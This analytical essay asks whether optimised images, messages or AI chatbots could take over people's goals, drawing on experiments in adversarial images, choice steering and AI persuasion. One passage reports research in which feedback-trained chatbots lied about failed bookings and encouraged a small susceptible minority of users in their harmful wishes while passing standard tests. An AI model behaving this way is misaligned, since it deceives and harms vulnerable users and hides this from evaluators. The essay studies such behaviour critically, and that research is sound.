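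The flicker could give a child a seizure even if the child didn't follow the story, believe anything or recognise what was on the screen, so an image can disrupt the brain without meaning anything to the viewer. But neurons that all fire together can't carry different messages, so by synchronising them the flicker destroys the capacity a sender would need to give the viewer a plan. It also left the great majority of the audience unharmed.

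### The "it looks like X" objection

The sceptic thinks pictures influence behaviour only through what they look like. If so, advertisements should affect people much as the things they show would. On a hot day, for example, a picture of a cold drink is tempting because the drink itself would be.

The experiments on people fit this view, but they could hardly have contradicted it, because the researchers only asked what the pictures looked like. The results therefore don't show whether a picture can change behaviour by some other route.

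If the objection is right, a sender can only exploit things that people already respond to, which is a serious obstacle to takeover but not to deception. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that someone might alter a photograph of a politician to make the politician seem unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues consider it an open question whether alterations can target such impressions. If they can, the picture would still affect the vote through a judgement, "looks untrustworthy", and the voter would still be trying to elect someone honest. In the terms of the bakery example, the picture would have changed a belief without installing a goal.

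The Pokémon broadcast shows that the objection does not apply to everything vision does. The monkey experiments hint at another exception, because Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues greatly changed the firing of neurons with alterations that left the pictures looking almost the same. The inferior temporal cortex has connections to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, and to the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. The researchers speculate that alterations might one day change activity in those areas without disturbing what the viewer sees. Someone might then feel uneasy about a photograph without knowing why.

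The same finding could equally well support the sceptic's objection. If the firing changes so much while the picture still looks the same, later stages of the brain may treat many different patterns of activity as equivalent. Measuring behaviour would help to settle this. Until then, the objection is a reasonable generalisation about how pictures affect people, with one known exception that disables the viewer.

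### Whether attacks that transfer must look the part

The reader who defended the takeover claim conceded that attacks that work on many different machines also look more reasonable to people. The sceptic took this as strong evidence against manipulative images. The defender had argued that the brain is such a complicated network of neurons that some input must have a strange effect on it. But if one image fools systems with very different designs, the explanation must be something that all good interpreters of images have in common, rather than the quirks of any one system.

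Most of the evidence supports the sceptic here. The images that changed people's reports most came from robust networks and contained recognisable features. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes the same pattern in models of the brain. Alterations designed on standard models looked like noise, while those designed on robust models looked meaningful and transferred reliably to other models. The researchers plan to use the images in later experiments on people. Veerabadran and colleagues found that participants preferred alterations from a type of network that relies more on shape, and that these alterations tended to follow the edges of objects.

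Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give an image designed to fool it, including images that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and images. They thought participants were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for this, agreement fell to near chance. So here too, when people agreed with the machine, they were probably responding to a resemblance they could see.

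The smallest alterations used by Veerabadran and colleagues, a change of two levels, biased people's choices even though they seem like noise. This is not necessarily a counterexample, because such alterations can contain real information. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial examples. The essay illustrates these with birds altered to pass for bicycles and bicycles altered to pass for birds. The network still did well on ordinary photographs, so it must have learned from patterns in the alterations that really do go with birds or bicycles, even though people do not notice them. An omelette altered towards "cat" may therefore resemble a cat in ways that are measurable but very faint.

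All the experiments on people began with attacks on machines, so they could only reveal weaknesses that people and machines share. The sceptic therefore cannot infer from them that every attack on a person has to resemble the thing it imitates, because people may also have weaknesses that machines lack. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument, by Ford and colleagues, that any classifier that sometimes makes mistakes on ordinary variations of its input will have adversarial examples when the input has as many dimensions as an image. This would apply to people, but their adversarial examples need not be the same as a machine's. Finding those that affect only people would require learning from people's reactions.

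### Sohl-Dickstein's case for worrying more

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both the Elsayed and Veerabadran experiments, thinks the results make targeted manipulation more plausible. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he said he feared that he would not stand a chance against media generated live for his own brain. He also showed the audience two nearly identical pictures and asked which looked more like a cat. By his estimate, about 50% more hands went up for the one altered towards "cat". That effect is much larger than the 2% to 3% bias in the published experiment, but a show of hands is poor evidence, partly because people can see how their neighbours vote.

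He argues that adversarial examples give an attacker extraordinarily precise control over artificial networks. The experiments show that the human brain is not entirely immune to them, although many people assumed it was. He concludes that people should worry more about "manipulative superstimuli", artificial stimuli that provoke a stronger response than anything natural. Veerabadran and colleagues add that a weak effect on each person can still be reliable across a population, and that a computer can produce the alterations automatically.

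These experiments rule out one reason for complacency, the belief that attacks on machines exploit flaws that brains do not have. How much more anyone should worry depends on the size of the effect and on what it changes.

If ten million people each chose between two products, a shift from 50% to 52% would move 200,000 sales, which a manufacturer would gladly pay for. But the shift appeared when people had no better basis for choosing. Shoppers who prefer one product, or voters who support one candidate, are more like the participants who had to name a single altered picture and usually named it correctly.

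A more important difference for takeover is what the effect changes. A classifier's only output is a label, so an attacker who chooses the label controls everything the classifier does. A person's judgement about a picture is only one of many things that go into a decision. Someone who mistakes a dog for a frog still has the same goals, and will probably notice the mistake once they see or hear more of the animal. To control a person as fully as an attacker controls a classifier, a sender would need to change the person's goals, and none of these experiments came close to that.

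Sohl-Dickstein's more personal fear, of a feed made for him alone, does not really depend on whether invisible changes to pixels can fool people. Such a feed could show him things he would easily recognise, and use his reactions to find which of them kept him watching.

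## How an optimiser could search for stimuli that work

Even if some stimulus could take over a person's planning, a sender would still have to find it. The sender could build a model of people and test stimuli on it, or show many stimuli to many real people and keep the ones that do best. The sender could also work on a single person, choosing each message based on how that person reacted to the last. These methods can be combined, but they fail for different reasons.

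### Searching on a model of people

Experiments on simulated people can take little computing time. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed fifty experiments on how people choose between options and ran them on simulated participants. Each experiment had 25 participants who made about 96 choices each, for a total of about 120,000 choices, and the whole run took roughly 24 hours on one graphics processor. The agents used the results to build theories of how people choose. These theories were then tested on ten experiments with real people and could generalise to them.

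The simulated participants came from Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 language model adapted to predict human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, covering more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained the model to predict each choice from what came before it. They kept back the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

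Centaur's predictions were scored by negative log-likelihood. If the model gave probability *p* to what the person actually did, the score for that choice is −ln *p*, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks. A model would score 0.44 if it gave the person's actual choice a probability of e⁻⁰·⁴⁴, or about 64%, every time. For the specialised models, the equivalent is 57%. Centaur is clearly better, but a sender who relied on it would still often be wrong.

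It also worked on some experiments unlike those in its training data. On a game with three options, when the most similar games in its training data had two, its score was equivalent to 66%, compared with 38% for a specialised model. On logic problems based on a law school admission test, a subject that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data, the equivalent fell to 19%, compared with 15% for Llama without the extra training.

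Critics have questioned what these scores show. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition and argues that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including behaviour that no human could produce. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) examined both how well Centaur predicts choices and how well it generates them. Generating a whole session is a different ability, because the model builds on its own mistakes instead of being corrected at every step by a person's real choices. Binz and colleagues had run simulations of this type on three tasks and found them human-like, but the later paper concludes, as its title indicates, that Centaur has not yet done for the mind what AlphaFold did for predicting the shapes of proteins.

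A sender might not care whether a model has the right mechanism if it predicts well, but the mechanism matters when the sender tries an unfamiliar stimulus. Someone who has only memorised tide tables can say when the water will be high next Tuesday, but not how a new harbour wall would affect the tide.

Researchers have also interviewed about 1,000 people and had a language model answer questionnaires as each of them would, and Meta's TRIBE models predict the brain activity that films evoke. A sender looking for a pattern of light would need something like TRIBE, because Centaur takes only text as input. But predicting someone's brain activity is not enough to predict what they will do, and questionnaires record what people say about themselves rather than what they do. None of these models was trained on cases in which a stimulus gave somebody a new goal, so a search for stimuli that could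 do this would rely on predictions outside their training data.

### Why the best stimulus on a model may fail on people

A model's prediction of a message's effect is the true effect plus an error. When a sender runs thousands of messages through the model and picks the one with the highest prediction, that message probably has a large true effect, but the model probably also overestimates that effect by a lot.

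Suppose the true effects of 1,000 messages vary around their average with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the model's errors vary independently by the same amount. If both follow the usual bell curve, the message with the highest prediction will seem to be about 4.6 points better than average. Only half of that is real. In general, the real share of the predicted advantage is

σ² / (σ² + ε²),

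where σ is the standard deviation of the true effects and ε that of the errors. If the errors are three times as large as the true differences, the winner will look 10 points better than average and really be 1 point better.

In practice the problem can be worse, because models make bigger errors on inputs unlike their training data. Suppose the search also includes 1,000 messages so strange that they affect no one, and the model's predictions for them scatter by five points. The best of them will seem to be 16 points better than average. The search will therefore almost certainly return one of these ineffective messages, and a more thorough search will return another that looks even better.

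Similarly, the image alterations that Veerabadran and colleagues designed using artificial networks affected other networks far more than they affected people. The usual remedies are to keep the search close to familiar inputs, which gives up the chance of finding anything extraordinary, or to test the best-scoring stimuli on people and retrain the model on the results.

### Searching by trial on many people

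Trials on real people avoid errors of that kind, but they need a lot of people. Suppose that about half of those who see a typical message do what the sender wants, such as clicking on a link, and that the sender would like to detect a message that raises this by one percentage point. The standard formula for comparing two groups is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *n* is the number of people in each group, *p* is the rate (0.5) and *d* is the difference (0.01). The first two numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The answer is about 39,000, or 40,000 in round numbers, so testing 1,000 messages takes 40 million exposures.

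If the true effects again vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the 1,000 messages will be about 3.2 points better than the average. The best of a million would be only about 4.9 points better, and testing them all in this way would take 40 billion exposures, or five for every person on Earth.

A sender who only wants a good message does not need firm evidence about every message. They can test each one on far fewer people and accept that the apparent winner may not be the best.

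| People per message | Exposures for 1,000 messages | Average true gain of the apparent winner |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400,000 | 1.2 points |
| 2,500 | 2.5 million | 2.3 points |
| 40,000 | 40 million | 3.1 points |

Testing in rounds would cut the total from 40 million exposures to 4.5 million. A sender could show each of the 1,000 messages to 2,500 people, keep the 50 that perform best and show each of those to 40,000 more. The truly best message has about a four-in-five chance of surviving the first round.

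Pooling data across messages can reduce the number of people needed even further. Suppose every message has ten parts, such as the headline, the picture and the closing line, and each part comes in two versions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible messages. If the sender shows each of 80,000 people a random combination, about 40,000 will see each version of every part, so the same people provide enough data to find the better version of all ten parts. This works only if each part's effect doesn't depend on the others. A joke that helps under one headline may be offensive under another, and a sender who wants to learn about such combinations needs more data.

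A sender can also use a model to choose which messages to test. Suppose the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects. The sender could generate a million messages, test only the 1,000 with the highest predictions and expect the best to be about 4.5 points better than the average of the million. Without the model, the same number of exposures would give a gain of 3.2 points. The model's errors matter less here because the final choice is based on tests with people.

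A large company could do all of this. A platform with a billion users could collect 40 million exposures by showing one message to 4% of them. But those figures are for an outcome that the platform can measure within seconds. If the sender wants a lasting change, it has to wait after each round of testing to see whether the change lasts. Twenty rounds with a three-month wait after each would take five years.

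A search for takeover might also differ from this because a successful stimulus would be easy to recognise but hard to find. If it worked on nearly everybody, testing it on a handful of viewers would be enough to show that. But if one image in a billion worked and the rest did nothing, a sender would have to show something like a billion images, and would learn nothing from each failure about where to look next. The search becomes much easier if near misses have part of the effect, because the sender can then improve them step by step. Mild persuasion can be improved this way, since a slightly better advertisement sells slightly more. Nobody knows whether gradual improvements could lead from a good advertisement to a stimulus that installs a goal.

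### An adversary that learns from each choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program to steer people's choices and tested it in three simple games. They first trained a small neural network to predict people's next moves, using records of play under normal conditions. They then trained the steering program, called the adversary, against this network, because training it directly on people would have been too slow. The adversary used reinforcement learning, trying different tactics and coming to favour those that earned it the most points. After this training, the researchers tested it on real players recruited online.

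In one game, people chose repeatedly between a square on the left and a square on the right, and a smiling or sad face showed whether they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay. It was designed to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could not simply assign more rewards to the target. The target received 76.4% of choices when the adversary played against the network, which had been trained on data from 484 people, and 70% when it played against 157 new people.

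It did this mainly by hiding rewards. It put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to look there. Once a player had settled on the target, it gave rewards only occasionally, which saved them for later and hardly weakened the preference. If the player switched to the other square, it briefly gave rewards more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward. For them, it placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

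The adversary's success also depended on having the right model of its target. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard rule by which computer programs learn from rewards. This adversary steered Q-learners to the target 73.4% of the time, but steered the network that imitated people there only 58.1% of the time. The adversary designed for people steered Q-learners to the target only 55.2% of the time.

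In another game, which tested reactions, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which came up in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and received no information about how the player was doing. It spread them through the session but put more towards the end, when people's attention had flagged in the earlier data. Players made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

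In the last game, which was about trust, the player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary aimed to earn as much as it could. It repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments. Another version aimed to equalise the two sides' earnings and reduced the gap between them. Both versions did slightly worse against people than against the network.

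The players wanted money throughout. The adversary changed their beliefs about which square paid or how far they could trust their partner, and they would presumably have chosen differently if they had seen the hidden rewards. This was therefore deception rather than takeover, but it shows that a program can learn to deceive people from data about ordinary behaviour, without anyone telling it which human weaknesses to use.

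### A competition to steer choices

The game with two squares came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. The aim was to test whether mathematical models of choice could influence people more efficiently than psychological rules of thumb. Entrants had 100 choices in which to create a preference, again with 25 rewards on each side. Some submitted a fixed schedule of rewards, and others an algorithm that reacted to the player. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people and assigned more participants to the entries that were doing well, much as a sender might when testing messages in rounds.

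The winner was a set of rules that Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) wrote by hand and described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They thought people like regular patterns for their own sake. Their algorithm first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the player tried the other side, the pattern stopped until they came back and stuck with the target. The algorithm mostly placed the other side's rewards on trials when the player was committed to the target and would not see them, or in the last few trials.

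Players chose the target 69.8% of the time. They won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Players who split their choices fairly evenly won about 28.

A few rules based on intuition did as well as the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues had trained, although the two were tested on different groups of people. Perhaps the game allows little more than 70%. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues doubt this, because they chose many details of their algorithm arbitrarily and expect better choices to produce a stronger bias.

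They also point out how different the game is from ordinary life. The bias they created was 1.16 standard deviations, whereas a review they cite put the average effect of nudges, small changes to how people encounter a choice, at 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Players had no reason to prefer either side and learned about the rewards only from the algorithm. Someone deciding how to vote or where to work already has preferences and can ask other people.

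### Training that finds susceptible users

A system that talks to millions of people can combine large-scale trials with adaptation to each person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot to earn its users' approval. Other language models simulated the users and rated the chatbot's replies as good or bad. Training made well-rated replies more likely, and the researchers then repeated the cycle with the updated chatbot.

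Before this training, the chatbot's replies were almost entirely harmless. After a few cycles it had learned to say whatever earned approval. It agreed with extreme political views. When a ticket-booking tool failed, the chatbot told users the booking had gone through, because they could not see the error and disliked hearing about one. It also said less about the risks to users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.

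Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot in therapy-like conversations where users described a temptation, such as drugs or violence. Most users rewarded good advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to give in. Background information about the minority included hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users belonged to this group, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still learned to do this without the hints that they were gullible.

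The chatbot treated vulnerable people differently because this raised its average rating without lowering its ratings from other users, though nobody had told it to look for them. Such behaviour is also hard to detect because it is limited to some users. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, a chatbot trained with a group of users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as it had before training. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but the booking assistant switched from lying to talking users out of making a booking.

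Williams and colleagues used simulated users and instructed them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would respond like this. They argue that the number hardly matters if 2% of users is enough for a chatbot to learn the behaviour. That is a good reason to expect chatbots to learn to flatter and encourage whoever rewards them. It doesn't show that any of those people could acquire a new goal, because the simulated users in the therapy conversations already wanted to do what the chatbot encouraged.

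The chatbot also learned only from quick results. Most conversations lasted one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried training it on conversations of up to ten exchanges, the training became unstable and did not make the chatbot much more harmful than the shorter conversations had. The researchers expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer periods improve.

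### Not knowing the person

Suppose a population is divided equally into people who respond only to fear, only to flattery, only to money and only to duty. A sender who knows nothing about a person has a one-in-four chance of choosing a message that works. A yes-or-no answer that rules out two of the types raises the chance to one in two, and a second answer that rules out one of the remaining two makes success certain.

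Under Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, each bit a sender observes can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty about the outcome. Most of what people reveal helps the sender less than this. In the game with two squares, the adversary learns at most one bit about the player from each choice, and much less if the choice was easy to predict.

Knowing the person's type would not help a sender who had only one message. This follows from Ashby's law of requisite variety. If there are *D* types of person and *R* messages, and no message produces the same result in two types, the sender can't reduce the number of different results below *D*/*R*. With 1,000 types and ten messages, that is at least 100 results. To produce the same result in everyone, the sender would need 1,000 messages and about ten bits of information to choose the right one for each person.

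A sender might collect ten bits in a short conversation, but people do not come in fixed types. The same person may react differently when tired, after bad news or on hearing a joke for the second time, and the sender has to learn about these changes as they happen. Learning about individuals can also take a lot of data and help only a little, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment with ambiguous digits. The winning algorithm in the competition reacted to every player's choices, but the preference it produced ranged from very strong to barely present.

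Centaur's scores give a rough idea of how much remains unknown. Its average of 0.44 is equivalent to 0.63 bits of uncertainty per choice, compared with one bit for a coin toss, even though Centaur could use the participant's earlier choices. A better model or more information about the person would remove some of this uncertainty, but some may always remain.

### Chaos in the brain

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the uncertainty doubles in every period of length *T*, an initial error *e* grows to a size *E* that matters after a time

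*T* log₂(*E*/*e*).

Measuring the system a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by only about ten doubling periods, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. This is why detailed weather forecasts are no better than historical averages after about ten days, even though shorter-range forecasts have improved steadily. Greater intelligence can't remove the limit, because every measurement has some error.

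If brains are chaotic, even an extremely capable sender could not predict far in advance how a particular person would respond to a long sequence of images. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically in some conditions but not in others. It is still unclear whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny disturbances until they change what a person does, or whether something at an intermediate scale damps them.

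A person could still be influenced even if their brain were chaotic. A pinball's exact path is unpredictable after a few bounces, but a good player can control the ball without predicting it, by keeping it where the flippers can reach it and correcting its course each time it comes back. Small pushes can have large effects in a chaotic system, which helps a sender who can keep watching and pushing, but a sender who stops watching loses control.

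People also correct their own course. Someone who sets out for work will usually get there even if a dog distracts them on the way, so their arrival is easy to predict although their exact path is not. Chaos is therefore a bigger obstacle to controlling someone's movements than to changing their goal. It may still protect people, because they receive far more information about their own state than any outsider does and can respond to it sooner. If a sender's pushes are small and infrequent, the person may already have compensated for them.

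### How much weaker a broadcast is

One reader of "Trojan Sky" said the attack was weak because the attackers were broadcasting blind. Ngo replied that they could experiment on other people first. Such experiments would let them correct a model's errors and find the pattern that works best on people in general, but they still could not tailor it to the individual viewer.

With four types of person and four appeals, a broadcaster can get round part of this problem by showing all four appeals, one after another. This takes more time, but the broadcaster doesn't need to know which type each viewer is. A thousand one-minute appeals would take about 17 hours, which is not long for a sky that people can see every night. The method fails if an unsuccessful appeal puts people on their guard, or if the viewer stops watching. It also fails when each step has to build on the viewer's reaction to the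 one before, because the number of possible sequences grows too fast. With four possible reactions at every step, twenty steps would need 4²⁰ sequences, or about a trillion.

In a simple task, the measured advantage of feedback is fairly small. In the competition, the two versions of the winning algorithm beat the best fixed schedule by somewhere between 2 and 8 percentage points, which puts that schedule at around 65%. So about three-quarters of the bias could be produced without reacting to the player. The algorithm and the schedule also used different ideas, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. The fixed schedule's task was also easier than the sky's would be, because it had to create only a mild preference over 100 choices and all the players were in much the same situation.

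Taking over someone's planning would probably involve many more steps, with more ways for people to differ at each one, so a lack of feedback should matter more. That supports the reader's view that a one-way attack would be weak. The reader also noticed that a fully controlled victim could have reported back and received improved instructions. Glitchers had shambled about the desert for centuries and apparently none had ever done this, which suggested to the reader that the attack had failed and that its makers could not repair it.

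## What optimised messages and feeds do to people now

The best evidence on how strongly machines can influence people today comes from persuasion experiments, in which an AI system argues in ordinary language and the person can argue back. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. The researchers published their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

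In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy for about 14 minutes with either a human or a language model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

| Persuader | Who took part | Shift in opinion (points) |
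|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | Six leading language models | About 13 |

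The debaters chose the policies, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who had opposed the policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

These ratings show a change in belief, and possibly in preference. Someone who starts to support a policy after hearing that it would shorten hospital queues may want the same things as before and now think this policy will deliver them. A single rating can't distinguish this from a change in preference. It also can't show that anyone acquired a goal, because the researchers did not measure whether people planned anything differently or gave anything up.

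### Whether the rate of information matters

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether this explained the gap, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as much as a debater and wait about as long before each reply. Its estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points.

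A rough calculation suggests that the limit mattered so much because the debaters' readers spent most of the conversation waiting, while the AI could keep them reading. A debater who writes 54 words in 95 seconds sends 34 words a minute, or about three bits per second, but normal reading speed is about 233 words a minute.

The rate of information does matter, at least between the speed at which people type and the speed at which they read, but the returns diminish quickly. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation, more than five times the restricted AI's 350 or so, but this raised the effect only from roughly 10 points to roughly 14. People's reading speed also limits how much a sender can gain by writing faster.

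Typing also puts people at a disadvantage. A debater speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute would deliver almost five times as many words as one typing. The AI's lead might shrink a good deal in spoken debate, although voice and body language could change the result in other ways.

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasiveness depends mainly on the number of checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 in each conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across the groups of humans and versions of the AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. How much people suspected their partner of lying had almost nothing to do with how many of the claims were false.

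The number of claims is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of four or five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and did no better, so each of the debaters' claims must have had more effect, or the debaters had some other advantage. The restriction changed the length, the delay and the number of claims together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

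It is also unclear why making more claims should be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. In that last case, the AI would be like a broadcaster who doesn't know which of four appeals will work on a viewer and so shows all four.

### From opinions to money and signatures

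In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

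Linch (2026) points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, that the amounts were small. People may give away part of an unexpected pound much more readily than a monthly sum from their salary. The donors probably also already wanted to help children, in which case the AI changed their beliefs about how much a few pence could do. To find out whether the AI did more than that, the researchers would have had to tell donors that the money was not reaching any children and see whether they still gave.

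*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 14,779 British adults talked to an AI system. Some of them discussed a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, and they counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. A persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

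An AI that concentrated on facts about the issue changed opinions most but was the least effective at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for an AI that helped people plan how they would act and 23.7 for one that could combine all the techniques. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation style, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between a combination's effect on opinions and its effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

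Their further analysis suggests a reason. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. The AI seems to have got supporters to act on something they already wanted. Of the five effects a stimulus can have, this is closest to capturing attention, because the AI brought an existing aim to mind when people could act on it.

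This makes the large shifts in opinion weaker evidence for the takeover claim than they seem, because a sender who has moved someone's opinion by 13 points on a scale may still not get them to act.

### What training, prompting and personal data add

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger set of experiments on what makes an AI system persuasive. The experiments covered 19 language models, 76,977 people and 707 political issues.

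A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model increased its effect on opinions by about 1.6 points. The developer's refinements after initial training could matter more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. A model told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could.

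Hackenburg and colleagues also built an optimiser that searches using a model of people. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move opinion most. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points for freely available models and made a small one as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the commercial models, the gain was only about 0.6 points.

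That search was narrow because the same model wrote every draft from the same instructions, so the optimiser could only choose between fairly similar replies. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that the method would work better if it also chose between different strategies. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a wider search might find, but it shows that the method works on real people.

Information about the user, such as their age, politics and reasons for their current view, made models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. This counts against the fear that a sender who knows someone's history could say exactly the right thing to them. However, a few questionnaire answers reveal much less than years of browsing records. Every model in the study could also adapt to what people told it, so the 0.43 points are what background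 information added beyond that.

Evidence is mixed on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Even if the 41% to 52% advantage is real, it does not isolate the effect of feedback, because people who had a conversation also read more and spent longer on the subject.

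Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI with every setting optimised for persuasion has an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. With those settings, about 30% of the AI's claims were false, compared with 16% on average. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since a model instructed to make things up made more of them but was no more persuasive.

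A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. In a longer follow-up to the 2026 experiments on policy, 2,782 people rated the same policies again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When the people from the charity experiment received another £1 after four and a half months, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

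If 60% of the remaining change in opinion had faded every month, almost none would have been left after five months. So the change seems to fade fast at first and then more slowly, although the two follow-ups involved different models and policies.

### Voters in three countries

Most people have no firm opinion on most policies. They are more likely to have one about a presidential candidate, and the effects on support for candidates were smaller. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The AI moved support towards its candidate by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that shift remained a month later.

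The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put this at about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the previous two elections. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that the overall shift was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

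Views moved by up to ten points in Canada and Poland. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), Rand told the news agency AFP that roughly one person in ten in those countries switched when asked how they would vote that day. The effect also reached double figures in Massachusetts, on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject voters had probably thought about less than Donald Trump. People in the experiments with altered photographs were also easiest to sway when they had little other information.

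The study measured preferences between candidates. Changes in belief probably explain much of the shift, since supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of successful persuasion. A voter who switches because one candidate's tax plan now looks better still wants lower taxes. The study also recorded how people said they would vote, not what they did at the polling station weeks later.

### Advertising as a lower bound

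The lower bound that advertising sets on the influence of media helps the case for takeover only if advertising has a substantial effect.

*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands. For the typical brand, doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1%. For more than 80% of the brands, the last dollar spent on advertising lost money. These companies could see their own sales figures and had a strong incentive to find advertisements that worked.

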